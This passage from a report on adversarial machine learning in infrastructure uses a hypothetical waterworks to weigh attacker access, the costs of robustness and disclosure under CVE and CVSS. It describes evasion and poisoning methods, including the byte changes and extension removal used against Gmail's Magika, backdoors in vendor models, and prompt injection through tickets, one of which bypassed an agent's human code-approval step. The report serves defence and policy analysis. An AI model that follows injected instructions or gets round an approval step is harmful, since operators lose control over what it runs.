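| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | about 16% |
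| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | about 16% |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, which is a range that few companies set as their limit. That doesn't make the attacks irrelevant, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where 5,000 are available. Adding up the last three rows, about 24 percent of participants would be exposed to any attack that needs no more than 1,000 queries. The mismatch is therefore real for about half of the systems, which allow fewer than 100 queries or none, and much less important for the rest. (About a fifth of participants didn't answer.)

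Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Fewer than 11 percent of participants took between 10 and 30 percent of their data from public sources, and up to another 30 percent took more. So as many as 41 percent might have enough public data for such an attack. This is an upper limit, because no attacker could tamper with every public source, and companies may check the data before using it.

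Almost half of participants adapted models that someone else had trained. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model without access to the buyer's data. A utility that buys a detector from a vendor should therefore worry at least as much about the vendor's security as about its own training data.

The survey is a limited guide to infrastructure. About 15.5 percent of participants' companies were in health care and 4.8 percent in finance, but the published breakdown doesn't list energy or water separately. Participants reported only the access they knew about. An intruder inside a plant's network may have an employee's access, a situation the third-party figures don't describe.

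### Do most organisations need robust models?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should concentrate on accuracy and ordinary security. A robust model makes more mistakes on normal inputs and, by their account, can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train.

They support this with a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of predictions that an attacker has manipulated. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is about anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

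$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected cost of errors with the ordinary model, and the right side is the cost with the robust one. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z=pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of predictions involve attacks. A robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using, which is a demanding standard.

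The result changes completely if missing an attack is worse than an ordinary error. The waterworks' detector is 99 percent accurate, and attacks take up ten of the year's 525,600 minutes. If all errors are equally bad, the waterworks should give up no more than 0.002 of a percentage point of accuracy for robustness, which is too little to make robustness practical. If missing a minute of attack is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, it should accept a loss of up to 1.8 points, and at 10,000 times, up to about 16 points. Nobody knows the right ratio for a poisoned water supply, and an engineer could get almost any answer by choosing the ratio.

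The formula also leaves out how false alarms affect control room staff. A loss of 1.8 points would add about 27 false alarms a day to the existing 14, and staff who stop believing alarms will miss real attacks. A robust detector could therefore be worthwhile according to the formula and still make the plant less safe.

Raff and colleagues propose cheaper protections. A company can limit who can query a model, retrain it regularly so that attacks go out of date, and have people carefully check a random sample of its predictions, which would also help estimate $p$. The company can also cryptographically sign each piece of training data together with its label, so that later tampering can be detected.

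Raff and colleagues tested their view on eight publicised cases and found that other measures would usually have been enough. In China, for example, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign with a cryptographic key. A more robust face recogniser might have helped, but with these measures the office would not have had to depend on one.

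In another case, robust machine learning was one of the few good defenses. Researchers found words that made the antivirus program Cylance treat malware as harmless. Home users could buy the program, so anyone could take it apart and look for such words. Makers of industrial detectors have a similar problem if attackers can buy the product that protects a plant.

### Missing evidence and state attackers

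However, attacks on models may be happening without anyone noticing. If a falsified reading makes the dosing model add too much chlorine, the staff will probably suspect the sensor. To establish that an attacker had calculated the change to the reading, they would need a record of the model's exact inputs and someone able to analyse them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)". They call for research into forensic methods for recognising adversarial examples after an attack.

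It is also unclear whether practitioners would notice such attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked participants about this, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

However, the argument about missing evidence applies equally to any attack that leaves no trace, so it is a weak reason to spend heavily on one particular threat, though a good reason for a plant to keep records. By contrast, people have caught attackers using simple attacks.

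A stronger reply is that infrastructure faces unusual attackers. A criminal usually gives up when an attack costs more than it will earn, but a foreign state may spend years on a target for military or political reasons. Raff and colleagues accept this, and say that robustness should be a primary concern for governments and their suppliers, banks, other organisations that offer attackers a high reward, and companies whose models end up in other people's products. Many utilities and their vendors would fall into at least one of these groups, so the paper's title is misleading for readers who run infrastructure.

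A state would still often have easier options than attacking the model. Raff and colleagues give the example of changing a patient's diagnosis, where altering the medical record is much less work than altering the scan so that a model misreads it. Attacking the model makes more sense when intruders want to remain unnoticed for months, because a detector that keeps reporting normal operation is very useful to them.

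### A test on Gmail's malware scanner

Most of the evidence so far is about what attackers have done. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested what attackers could do to a system in daily use, Gmail's scanner for email attachments, with Google's permission. Three of the researchers had also worked on the retest of twelve language-model defences.

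Gmail can't run every malware scanner on every attachment, because that would be too slow. It first looks for known malware. A model called Magika then helps identify the file type, so that Gmail can send a PDF to the PDF scanner and a program to the scanner for programs. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file goes to a scanner built for a different type, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the right one.

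Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had released it as open source, with the same parameters that Gmail was using, so the researchers could calculate gradients on an exact copy. When the files didn't have to keep working, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the files working, by changing only parts such as comments and file names, they needed to change 13 bytes to reach the same success rate across seven common file types.

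They then sent a malicious PDF through the real Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. They needed more than a gradient-based attack, because Gmail also checks file extensions. A file ending in ".pdf" appeared to go to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so they had to remove the extension. The victim's computer would then have to open the file without its extension, or the attacker would have to persuade the victim to rename it. The paper describes one successful delivery and gives no success rate for the complete attack.

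The attempts to fix Magika show that conventional ways of making a model robust can also make it much less accurate. Adversarial training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90 percent. If the attacker changed more bytes than the training allowed for, the attack still succeeded almost every time. Retraining Magika from a different random start had a smaller downside and cut the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90 to 35 percent, but attackers could regain most of that success by training several imitations of Magika and fooling them all at once.

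Nasr and colleagues borrowed a step from encryption that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the private version of Magika reads them. An attacker who had trained 512 imitations with other keys succeeded only 20 percent of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. The step adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could send Gmail a very large number of test files, would succeed more often.

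This study supports both sides of the debate. Gradient-based attacks defeated part of a real system with very small changes, so the threat isn't confined to laboratories. But the attackers were researchers, and a secret key helped more than making the model robust, as Raff and colleagues might have predicted. The study's aim was only to make sure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system. The most direct lesson for a plant is to check whether its detector or assistant uses an unmodified public model, because an attacker could practise on an identical copy.

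### Attacks that need no gradients

The seminar's remark that real attackers guess describes prompt injection rather well. An attacker can write an instruction to a language model in plain English and see what happens. Guessing works poorly against a model that takes numerical inputs, because most random changes don't help the attacker.

This removes much of the gap between research and practice that Apruzzese and colleagues described in 2023. In Ma and colleagues' tests, even fixed injections often worked on the undefended model, and a criminal could copy one from a published paper without understanding how the model works. The people who attacked language-model defences in the 2025 competition also wrote text rather than calculating gradients.

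The earlier figures on access don't cover prompt injection, because Grosse and colleagues left it out of their six attacks and did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. With a grid assistant, who can write text that the model will read matters more than who can query it. A contractor without access to the assistant may still be able to attack it by filing a maintenance ticket that it reads.

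Some of Raff and colleagues' cheap protections also become weaker. Restricting queries does not stop an authorised operator from asking the assistant to read a malicious document. Signatures would reveal that somebody had altered an engineering manual after its approval, but a signature on a ticket shows only whose account it came from. A ticket from a dishonest contractor, or from someone who has stolen the contractor's password, would still have a valid signature.

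### How AI changes the cost of an attack

AI can also do some of the attacker's work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Building such a tool is mostly programming, which AI systems now do well.

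Suppose a criminal thinks attacking a plant's detector has a 10 percent chance of earning $50,000, so the attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If the attempt takes 80 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000 and isn't worth trying. If an AI system cuts the specialist's time to 10 hours and uses $500 of computing, the attempt costs $1,500 and becomes worth trying.

The criminal still won't necessarily attack the detector. If the same AI system cuts the cost of stealing an operator's password from $1,000 to $200, and the password is just as likely to lead to payment, stealing it is still the better plan. If AI makes every kind of attack cheaper, there will be more attacks, but attackers will switch to attacking models only if those attacks become cheaper relative to the alternatives.

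There is some reason to expect this, because attacking a model often means trying many small variations and keeping the ones that work, which is easy to automate. A commercial language model did this work in Ma and colleagues' tests, and more capable attacking models succeeded more often in the agent-swarm study. People still did better than automated search in the 2025 competition, but that result is a poor guide to how newer attacking models would perform.

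All these attackers could find out whether an attempt had worked. An outsider attacking a plant often can't, and AI doesn't remove that obstacle by itself. The obstacle matters less if the attacker can buy the same assistant or download the same model and practise elsewhere. Keeping the details of a system private therefore helps, as Gmail's secret key did, though a plant would be unwise to rely on secrecy alone.

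Cheaper attacks will probably change what criminals do more than what states do, because states could already afford specialists. In IEC 62443 terms, a person with level 2 skills may now be able to carry out an attack that used to require level 3. Past incidents also become less reliable for estimating $p$ in the cost model. In the waterworks example, where a missed minute of attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, a tenfold rise in attacks would increase the acceptable loss of accuracy from 1.8 points to about 16.

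Very little of this evidence comes from AI inside infrastructure. The prompt-injection tests used web browsing and office tasks. Gmail is a communications service, but its scanner doesn't operate physical equipment. The Chinese tax fraud, a real crime against a public body's AI, affected payments rather than power or water supplies. Blakely's study of the sodium facility comes closest to a working plant, but it involved no real attacker. A utility will have to estimate much of what attackers would do to its own AI from evidence in other industries.

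## Why do research defences seldom reach operating infrastructure?

Google now uses a research defence in Gmail's malware scanner, but Google owns the model, runs the service and can change either at any time. A waterworks is more likely to buy its model from a vendor and connect it to old equipment that has to keep running. Researchers seldom test defences under these conditions, and the people who would have to install them often have neither the time to do it nor responsibility for it.

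Thapa and colleagues call this the research-practice mismatch, the difference between the conditions under which researchers test AI defences and those under which operators must run them. For their CSIRO survey, they screened 250 publications, most from 2015 onwards, and kept 226. They coded these against fifty questions, such as whether security teams have enough AI expertise, then reviewed the evidence again to compare researchers' assumptions with operators' circumstances.

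Researchers typically assume that they can repeat an experiment offline, that data are available, that the system has clear boundaries and that the attacker's powers are limited. Thapa and colleagues found nine constraints that make real infrastructure different. The table shows how they apply to the waterworks.

| Operating constraint | Possible difficulty at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Continuous operation | Engineers can't stop dosing to install or reset a defence |
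| Short testing windows | They can't stage attacks on the live plant to see how the model reacts |
| Partial visibility | Staff see the model's output but little of how it arrived at it |
| Legacy equipment | Old controllers lack the computing power or data formats that the defence needs |
| Mixed IT and OT data | Someone has to match office network logs with sensor readings |
| Closed vendor models | The contract forbids staff to examine the model |
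| Tight timing | A correct warning arrives after the valve has moved |
| Low tolerance for false alarms | A needless shutdown leaves the water without disinfectant |
| Little time to intervene | An operator has minutes to understand an alarm and act |

Some of these constraints rule out one use of a defence but allow another. A source that Thapa and colleagues quote describes infrastructure that must respond in under 500 milliseconds, and recommends fast fixed rules for most cases and a language model only for selected ones. Certifying an answer from Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model takes far longer than making an ordinary prediction, so a plant with such a deadline would probably certify the model's answers on test data before installation and make only ordinary predictions during operation.

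The survey is better evidence that these constraints exist than of how common they are. Coding 226 publications involves judgement, and Thapa and colleagues caution that their counts measure how much people have written on a subject, not how often something happens. They support each constraint with only one or two quotations, and their example of partial visibility concerns the hidden workings of a language model rather than missing sensors. They coded 157 sources as evidence on the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders but only 23 on failures that spread from one system to another, so their account of how an AI failure might cascade through a grid is more a reasoned warning than a finding.

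### Four gaps between a paper and a plant

Thapa and colleagues describe four gaps that stop promising defences from becoming working safeguards. They define the gaps in general terms, but other sources provide examples.

A gap between principle and procedure arises when advice doesn't tell operators what to do. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and CISA, encourages owners to "action the principles". To follow its advice about returning to manual operation, an operator needs to know which reading should prompt the change, whether a manager must approve it, how to isolate the model and which records to save. No national agency could answer these questions for every plant, so staff at each plant have to write and rehearse their own procedure.

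A tool can work in a laboratory before anyone has prepared it for years of use. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes how researchers at the University of Bristol added explanations to a learned intrusion detector, hoping to encourage operators to adopt machine learning. Explanations may help, but a waterworks would still have to connect the detector to controllers of different ages and find someone to repair it when it breaks. Few university projects can promise support for as long as a plant keeps its equipment.

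Research defences can fail to reach operation when tests leave out conditions that determine whether a defence is usable. Researchers usually score a detector on whether it notices an attack, but in the 18 interviews by Fung and colleagues, people who protect industrial control systems often had trouble with later tasks, such as working out what had caused an alarm. They also mentioned limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology as barriers to adopting AI. Earlier slides by Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) also listed regulatory requirements among the practical challenges. The interviews were about using AI to protect a plant rather than protecting the AI itself, but both kinds of tool have to work in the same control rooms.

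Regular retraining, another example, can make gradient attacks outdated. But if the waterworks can install updates only during two planned outages a year, an attacker may have about six months to study each version of its model.

The framework-to-accountability gap arises because cybersecurity, safety, privacy and procurement rules use different terms and require different evidence, so it may be unclear who is accountable for the model. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports on financial firms that use AI to analyse information about threats. A security officer said that auditors would not accept a conclusion if staff could not explain how the system reached it. A team leader said that staff must be able to justify an AI tool's output in an internal compliance review before using it to respond to an incident. A detector that correctly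 identifies an attack could therefore still be of little use to the person who has to sign the report.

In the same study, 42.9 percent of survey respondents called data-related barriers a major challenge, and another 35.7 percent called them significant. Those percentages may have come from as few as 14 people, so the officer's explanation is probably more informative.

According to Thapa and colleagues, defences are hard to deploy if they need full access to the model, plenty of labelled data, intrusive testing, frequent retraining or aggressive automatic intervention. This suggests that restricting what an assistant is allowed to do has better prospects than adversarial training, because a waterworks can impose restrictions without seeing inside the model but needs the vendor's cooperation for adversarial training. The defences that worked best in Ma and colleagues' tests of prompt injection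 also restricted the agent, so the more practical option may also be the more effective one in this case.

### What practitioners have told researchers

The best-known figure on adoption, that "almost 90%" of organisations lack the right tools to secure their models, is now more than six years old. It comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 (88 percent) said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28 (89 percent), apparently because it counts the three government bodies that did not answer properly as lacking tools.

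Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against such attacks. One analyst was much more worried about phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". The sample included five health care organisations and two banks, but no energy or water company.

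Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, contrasted the "almost 90%" figure with the more than 2,300 papers that researchers had written on the subject in six years. The figure probably comes from the 2020 interviews, since Anderson and the interviewers all worked at Microsoft, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Anderson also took part in a red-team exercise on Microsoft systems that rely on machine learning, and concluded that access control and permissions were still the most important protections.

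Later studies looked at why defences were missing. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), nine of 15 interviewees believed that they already had techniques in place that worked as defences. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. An organisation that doesn't look for attacks on its models will find none, and may therefore conclude that it needs no defences.

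Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. Only one had actively tested a model for adversarial weaknesses, and none monitored their models for attacks.

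Practitioners seldom used research defences, partly because they misunderstood the attacks. One participant whose company offered its model over the internet believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's systems to use an adversarial example, when querying the model can be enough. Another expected the security team to stop any attack, but Mink and colleagues point out that an ordinary client who can query a model may be able to extract private data from it. Several participants had never worked with their company's security team. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and assumed it was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

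Nobody clearly had the job of protecting the model. Some participants felt personally responsible, while others thought it was the job of web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. Those who wanted to act struggled to find a defence they could use. They said they would look for one in the libraries and cloud services they already worked with, but none of them knew of any. Research papers were often too difficult, and one participant said that reproducing their results was "never straightforward".

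Mink and colleagues set out to identify obstacles, not to measure how common they were, and recruited participants through a freelancing website. Some participants worked on telecommunications or on oil and gas data, but nobody described a model that controlled a power or water plant. One participant worked for a defence contractor that took attacks on models seriously because it saw them "all the time". Even there, clients seldom asked for protection, and the team had to convince data suppliers that the threat was real.

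### Have things improved since?

No newer study repeats the 2020 question with a comparable sample, so the "almost 90%" figure has no current equivalent. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, but the survey found no such link for a machine learning background.

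This fits the older interviews but adds little evidence to them. Kakkad and colleagues made six comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would show an apparent link by chance about a quarter of the time. The two results for security (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035) would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Ten of the 12 participants had also worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with.

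One of the 15 participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) could not assure clients that the company's AI systems were secure, because it had no way to verify its own vendors' security. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies from six years and covers much more than security. It reports progress, but also limited training, uneven support from employers and a lack of measures suited to people's daily work. Mink and colleagues described similar problems in 2023, so these problems have probably not gone away.

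Industrial plants have trouble with ordinary security measures too. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a focus-group study of Croatian companies that assemble control systems for plants, cites earlier research that found people misconfigured passwords and access controls because old equipment gave them too little feedback. It also stresses that a plant's security often depends on relations between companies, which interviews with plant owners capture only in part. A plant that has not set up its access controls properly is unlikely to make a defence against adversarial examples its next priority, and probably shouldn't.

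### Who benefits, and who pays?

The evidence on researchers' incentives is mostly indirect. Hardly any of the conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined gave a cost in money, so peer reviewers evidently did not insist on one. Raff and colleagues describe a study that applied lessons from cybersecurity to attacks on models but considered only machine learning defences, not changes to the wider system or a manager's decision about whether the risk was acceptable. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study complained that papers presented clever new techniques but rarely explained whether they were feasible in practice.

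A researcher can show an improvement on a public dataset within months, and other researchers can check it. A year's trial at a water plant might reveal more about whether the defence works, but nobody else could repeat it, and the plant might not allow the researcher to publish the result. A researcher who needs publications to get a job therefore has good reason to choose the dataset. Conferences do accept some practical work. For example, the leading security conference USENIX Security published Mink and colleagues' interviews.

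Operators have good reasons to say little. An operator that publishes its alarm records may show attackers what its detector misses, and reporting a failed defence could embarrass the operator and annoy its vendor. Operators may also lack the information, because "legal and contractual barriers", in the words of a source quoted by Thapa and colleagues, can prevent a close investigation of a vendor's model. Researchers therefore keep using the same few testbeds, and operators can reasonably doubt that the results apply to their own plants.

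Money is also a barrier. The participant from the defence contractor estimated that protecting models properly would take three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. At $2 million a year, a utility with two million customers would spend $1 per customer, but one with 20,000 customers would spend $100 per customer, which small utilities can't afford.

A vendor could spread the cost of a defence over many utilities, but it has little reason to do so if customers don't ask for one. Customers may not ask because they assume they already have it. In the 2020 interviews, one organisation that rented its models said it simply expected the provider to supply robust ones. If vendors wait for such customers to ask, nobody pays for the defence.

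Defences can also reduce a model's accuracy. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because errors cost it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead. Another thought that customers would accept some loss of accuracy if the whole project would otherwise collapse. The bank can see in its accounts what lower accuracy costs, but it may never find out which attacks a defence prevented.

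### The case for research that no plant can use yet

Some researchers would object that fundamental research shouldn't be judged by its usefulness to a plant, because nobody can predict which results will matter. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. Mądry and colleagues' formula for the worst change to an input within a set limit gave researchers a common way to test defences, even though it isn't a product.

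Research on attacks can also help a plant that installs nothing, by saving it from a bad purchase. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined, which gave buyers a reason not to buy them. Thapa and colleagues write that the value of research for infrastructure depends on whether it remains deployable under operating constraints. This is a reasonable test for defences, but it is too narrow for research on attacks.

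Today's constraints will also change, though slowly. A controller that a plant installs in 2026 may still be running in 2041, so somebody has to work out now what it should be able to do. If researchers designed only for existing equipment, manufacturers would have less reason to build anything better.

It is probably fairest to judge a paper by what it claims. A paper that tests a defence only on photographs should not claim to protect power grids. If a paper claims to explain how models fail, reviewers should ask whether the explanation is right. If it claims to offer a practical defence for a plant, they should also ask about false alarms per day, computing time, access to the model and how often the defence needs retraining. Researchers could report most of this from experiments they already run.

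Some researchers have started with the people who would use the defence. For *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, Nunes, Kayan and colleagues interviewed experts in industrial security to make a machine learning defence more likely to reach a real plant. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects, in which practitioners can see how a model behaves before they have to trust it. A pilot would also let researchers see a plant's constraints first-hand, although a small utility would still need someone to pay for it.

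## Can a flaw in a model be reported and repaired like a flaw in software?

If a plant's operators find a flaw while testing a model before relying on it, they must report it to someone who can fix it. Ordinary software has an established routine for this. The routine works fairly well for AI when the flaw is in the program around the model, but much less well when it is in what the model has learned.

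### The software routine

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the supplier privately. They agree on an embargo, during which nobody publishes the details while the supplier prepares a fix. Security engineers call this coordinated disclosure. The supplier or another authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can identify it unambiguously. Somebody rates its severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The supplier then publishes a patch, and customers install it and check that the flaw has gone.

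Some AI flaws go through this routine without much trouble. A record in the GCVE vulnerability database describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract private discussions from GitLab, a code-hosting service. A researcher reported the flaw through a programme that pays for such reports. The record lists the affected versions, so customers only had to check their version number to find out whether they were exposed.

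Another GCVE record, from August 2026, concerns Amazon software for building AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before the agent runs it, and upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes this. A supplier can repair an approval step in ordinary code, even if the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

### A blind spot in the waterworks' detector

The waterworks' anomaly detector is a harder case. Suppose a tester finds that when one flow meter repeats a certain pattern of readings, the detector reports normal operation whatever the other sensors show. Somebody may have planted a backdoor by poisoning the vendor's training data. Or the pattern may have occurred only on quiet days, so the model learned to associate it with normal operation. The tester can't tell which, because the vendor doesn't share its training data.

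The tester asks for a CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules also forbid the organisations that assign numbers from deciding on the type of technology alone, so they cannot refuse a request just because the product uses machine learning.

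However, the rules advise against treating a way round "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. This advice could cover blind spots in anomaly detectors, all of which are imperfect. But a product that someone has made malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability. The same blind spot might therefore get a number if a saboteur caused it but not if it arose by accident, although an intruder could exploit it equally well. In unclear cases the rules favour assigning a number, which would probably help the tester.

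The vendor will often get to decide first. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide instead. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies it exists, the tester must use a dispute procedure. It may also be unclear who should receive the report. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, note that one organisation may own the original model, another the adapted copy and a third the patent on the training algorithm.

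### Scoring the blind spot

The GitLab record uses CVSS version 3.1, which adds a score for damage to a score for how easy the attack is. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the formula is

$$\text{base score}=6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]+8.22\,V K P U$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ measure the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. $V$ describes where the attacker has to be, $K$ how complex the attack is, $P$ what access privileges it needs and $U$ whether a user has to help. The scorer chooses each value from a short fixed list, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

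Suppose the attacker must be on the plant's network ($V=0.62$) with an ordinary user's account ($P=0.62$) and needs no help ($U=0.85$), and the attack is simple ($K=0.77$). The harm to integrity is high ($I=0.56$) and the other two harms are zero. The damage part is 3.60 and the ease part is 2.07, which gives a score of 5.7, or "medium". If the attack is complex ($K=0.44$), the score falls to 4.8, still medium.

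The formula has only these two settings for complexity, so it can't properly represent an attack that works 4 percent of the time before adaptation and 95 percent afterwards. The base score also leaves out what the detector protects, so a blind spot scores the same in a drinking-water plant as in an ornamental fountain. Owners can correct for this by stating how much integrity matters to them. If the water plant gives it the highest weight, the score rises to 7.5, or "high".

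OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, has drafted a severity score for AI vulnerabilities that builds on CVSS and also accounts for features of agents, such as their autonomy and access to tools. This score should suit a grid assistant better than a detector, which has neither.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends supplementing CVSS with SSVC, a method for deciding how urgently to act. The pilot is for AI companies whose models find flaws in other software, but the method would also be useful for flaws in a model, since the waterworks mainly needs to know whether it can wait for the next planned outage.

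### Telling people about a flaw without a patch

An embargo makes sense if a patch is on its way. At the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report, participants reached no consensus on what to do when no patch is possible. One participant thought more secrecy might be better, because publishing the flaw would help attackers. Another thought users should know about the flaw so they could protect themselves.

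The case for telling users is stronger at the waterworks, if the vendor can reach its customers privately. A plant that knows about the blind spot can check the flow meter against another instrument the same day, without waiting for a new model. The CVE Program doesn't require a particular disclosure policy, but its rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix exists.

### Why retraining is a poor patch

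To remove the blind spot itself, the vendor would probably have to retrain the detector. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive, can make a model worse on ordinary inputs, and is rarely guaranteed not to create new vulnerabilities. Adversarial training made Gmail's Magika less accurate, for example. If retraining raised the detector's false alarm rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, staff would get about 2,600 more false alarms a year, and might miss more attacks as a result than the blind spot would have hidden.

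A software patch also normally works on every copy of the same version. But if the vendor has tuned the detector separately for each plant, only some copies may have the blind spot, and a fix that works at one plant may fail at another. A model that keeps learning from new data could lose the blind spot without a repair and later regain it.

The repair is also hard to verify. With ordinary software, a programmer can inspect the corrected lines and repeat the original attack. Repeating the flow-meter pattern on a retrained detector shows only that this exact pattern no longer works. Even if the detector passed tests on 3,000 random variations, that would be weak evidence that it could withstand an attacker who searches for one that still works. Musser and colleagues cite research showing that even a model that meets a formal definition of "patched" may still have the vulnerability.

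The waterworks can't retrain a vendor's model anyway, but it can mitigate the flaw, meaning it can reduce the chance or the effects of an attack while the flaw remains. For example, it could add a rule that raises an alarm when the flow meter's reading doesn't match the pump's power use. Musser and colleagues expected AI security to rely more on mitigation, and more organisations to keep using systems with known flaws. System administrators already do this with ordinary software that is hard to patch.

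### The workshop's recommendations

CSET at Georgetown University and a Stanford programme on technology policy held the workshop in July 2022 for industry security staff, academics, lawyers and government officials. The participants identified four differences between AI vulnerabilities and ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the detector illustrates three of them. AI vulnerabilities come from an interaction between training data and algorithm, they may be impossible to patch, and they may be short-lived or limited to one copy. The fourth difference is that people often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Wearing sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, for instance, but few people would call that an attack.

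Participants still thought that existing processes were broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities and that the differences didn't justify separate ones. They recommended experimenting with extensions, and organisations have acted on this. According to Cisco, the maintainers of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, added an entry in 2024 on failing to check AI output. They also updated an entry on recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. By October 2025, a working group had drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get CVE numbers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) now assigns CVE numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products.

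The CVE catalogue reflects some of this work. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model, a spam filter that attackers could copy to get past it. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 1.57 percent involved AI. About 670 entries, or 0.52 percent of the total, involved attacks on AI itself, and most of the other AI-related entries were ordinary vulnerabilities in software that AI products depend on. The 670 is a rough figure, because a classifier that wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of the other entries would produce nearly that many false positives.

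The report also called for closer collaboration between adversarial machine learning researchers and security practitioners, partly because researchers were studying unlikely attackers, such as ones who can alter single pixels. There has been some progress, such as the test of Gmail's scanner, but when Sinha and colleagues compared published work on AI red teaming with published work on cyber red teaming in 2025, the two still barely overlapped.

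Agencies have only partly followed the advice to explain how AI fits into their security rules. The guidance from CISA and its Australian partner on AI in operational technology is useful but not binding. The report also asked governments to pay for open-source defences and to provide test beds or audits. Mink and colleagues' interviews suggest that this help was needed. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences "can take hundreds".

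One recommendation was to leave the law unchanged. The main US anti-hacking law depends largely on unauthorised access, which many attacks on models don't require. A contractor who files a malicious maintenance ticket, for example, may be entitled to file tickets. But participants thought other laws probably covered malicious attacks already, and a new offence of "AI hacking" might be too broad.

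### Should AI flaws have their own system?

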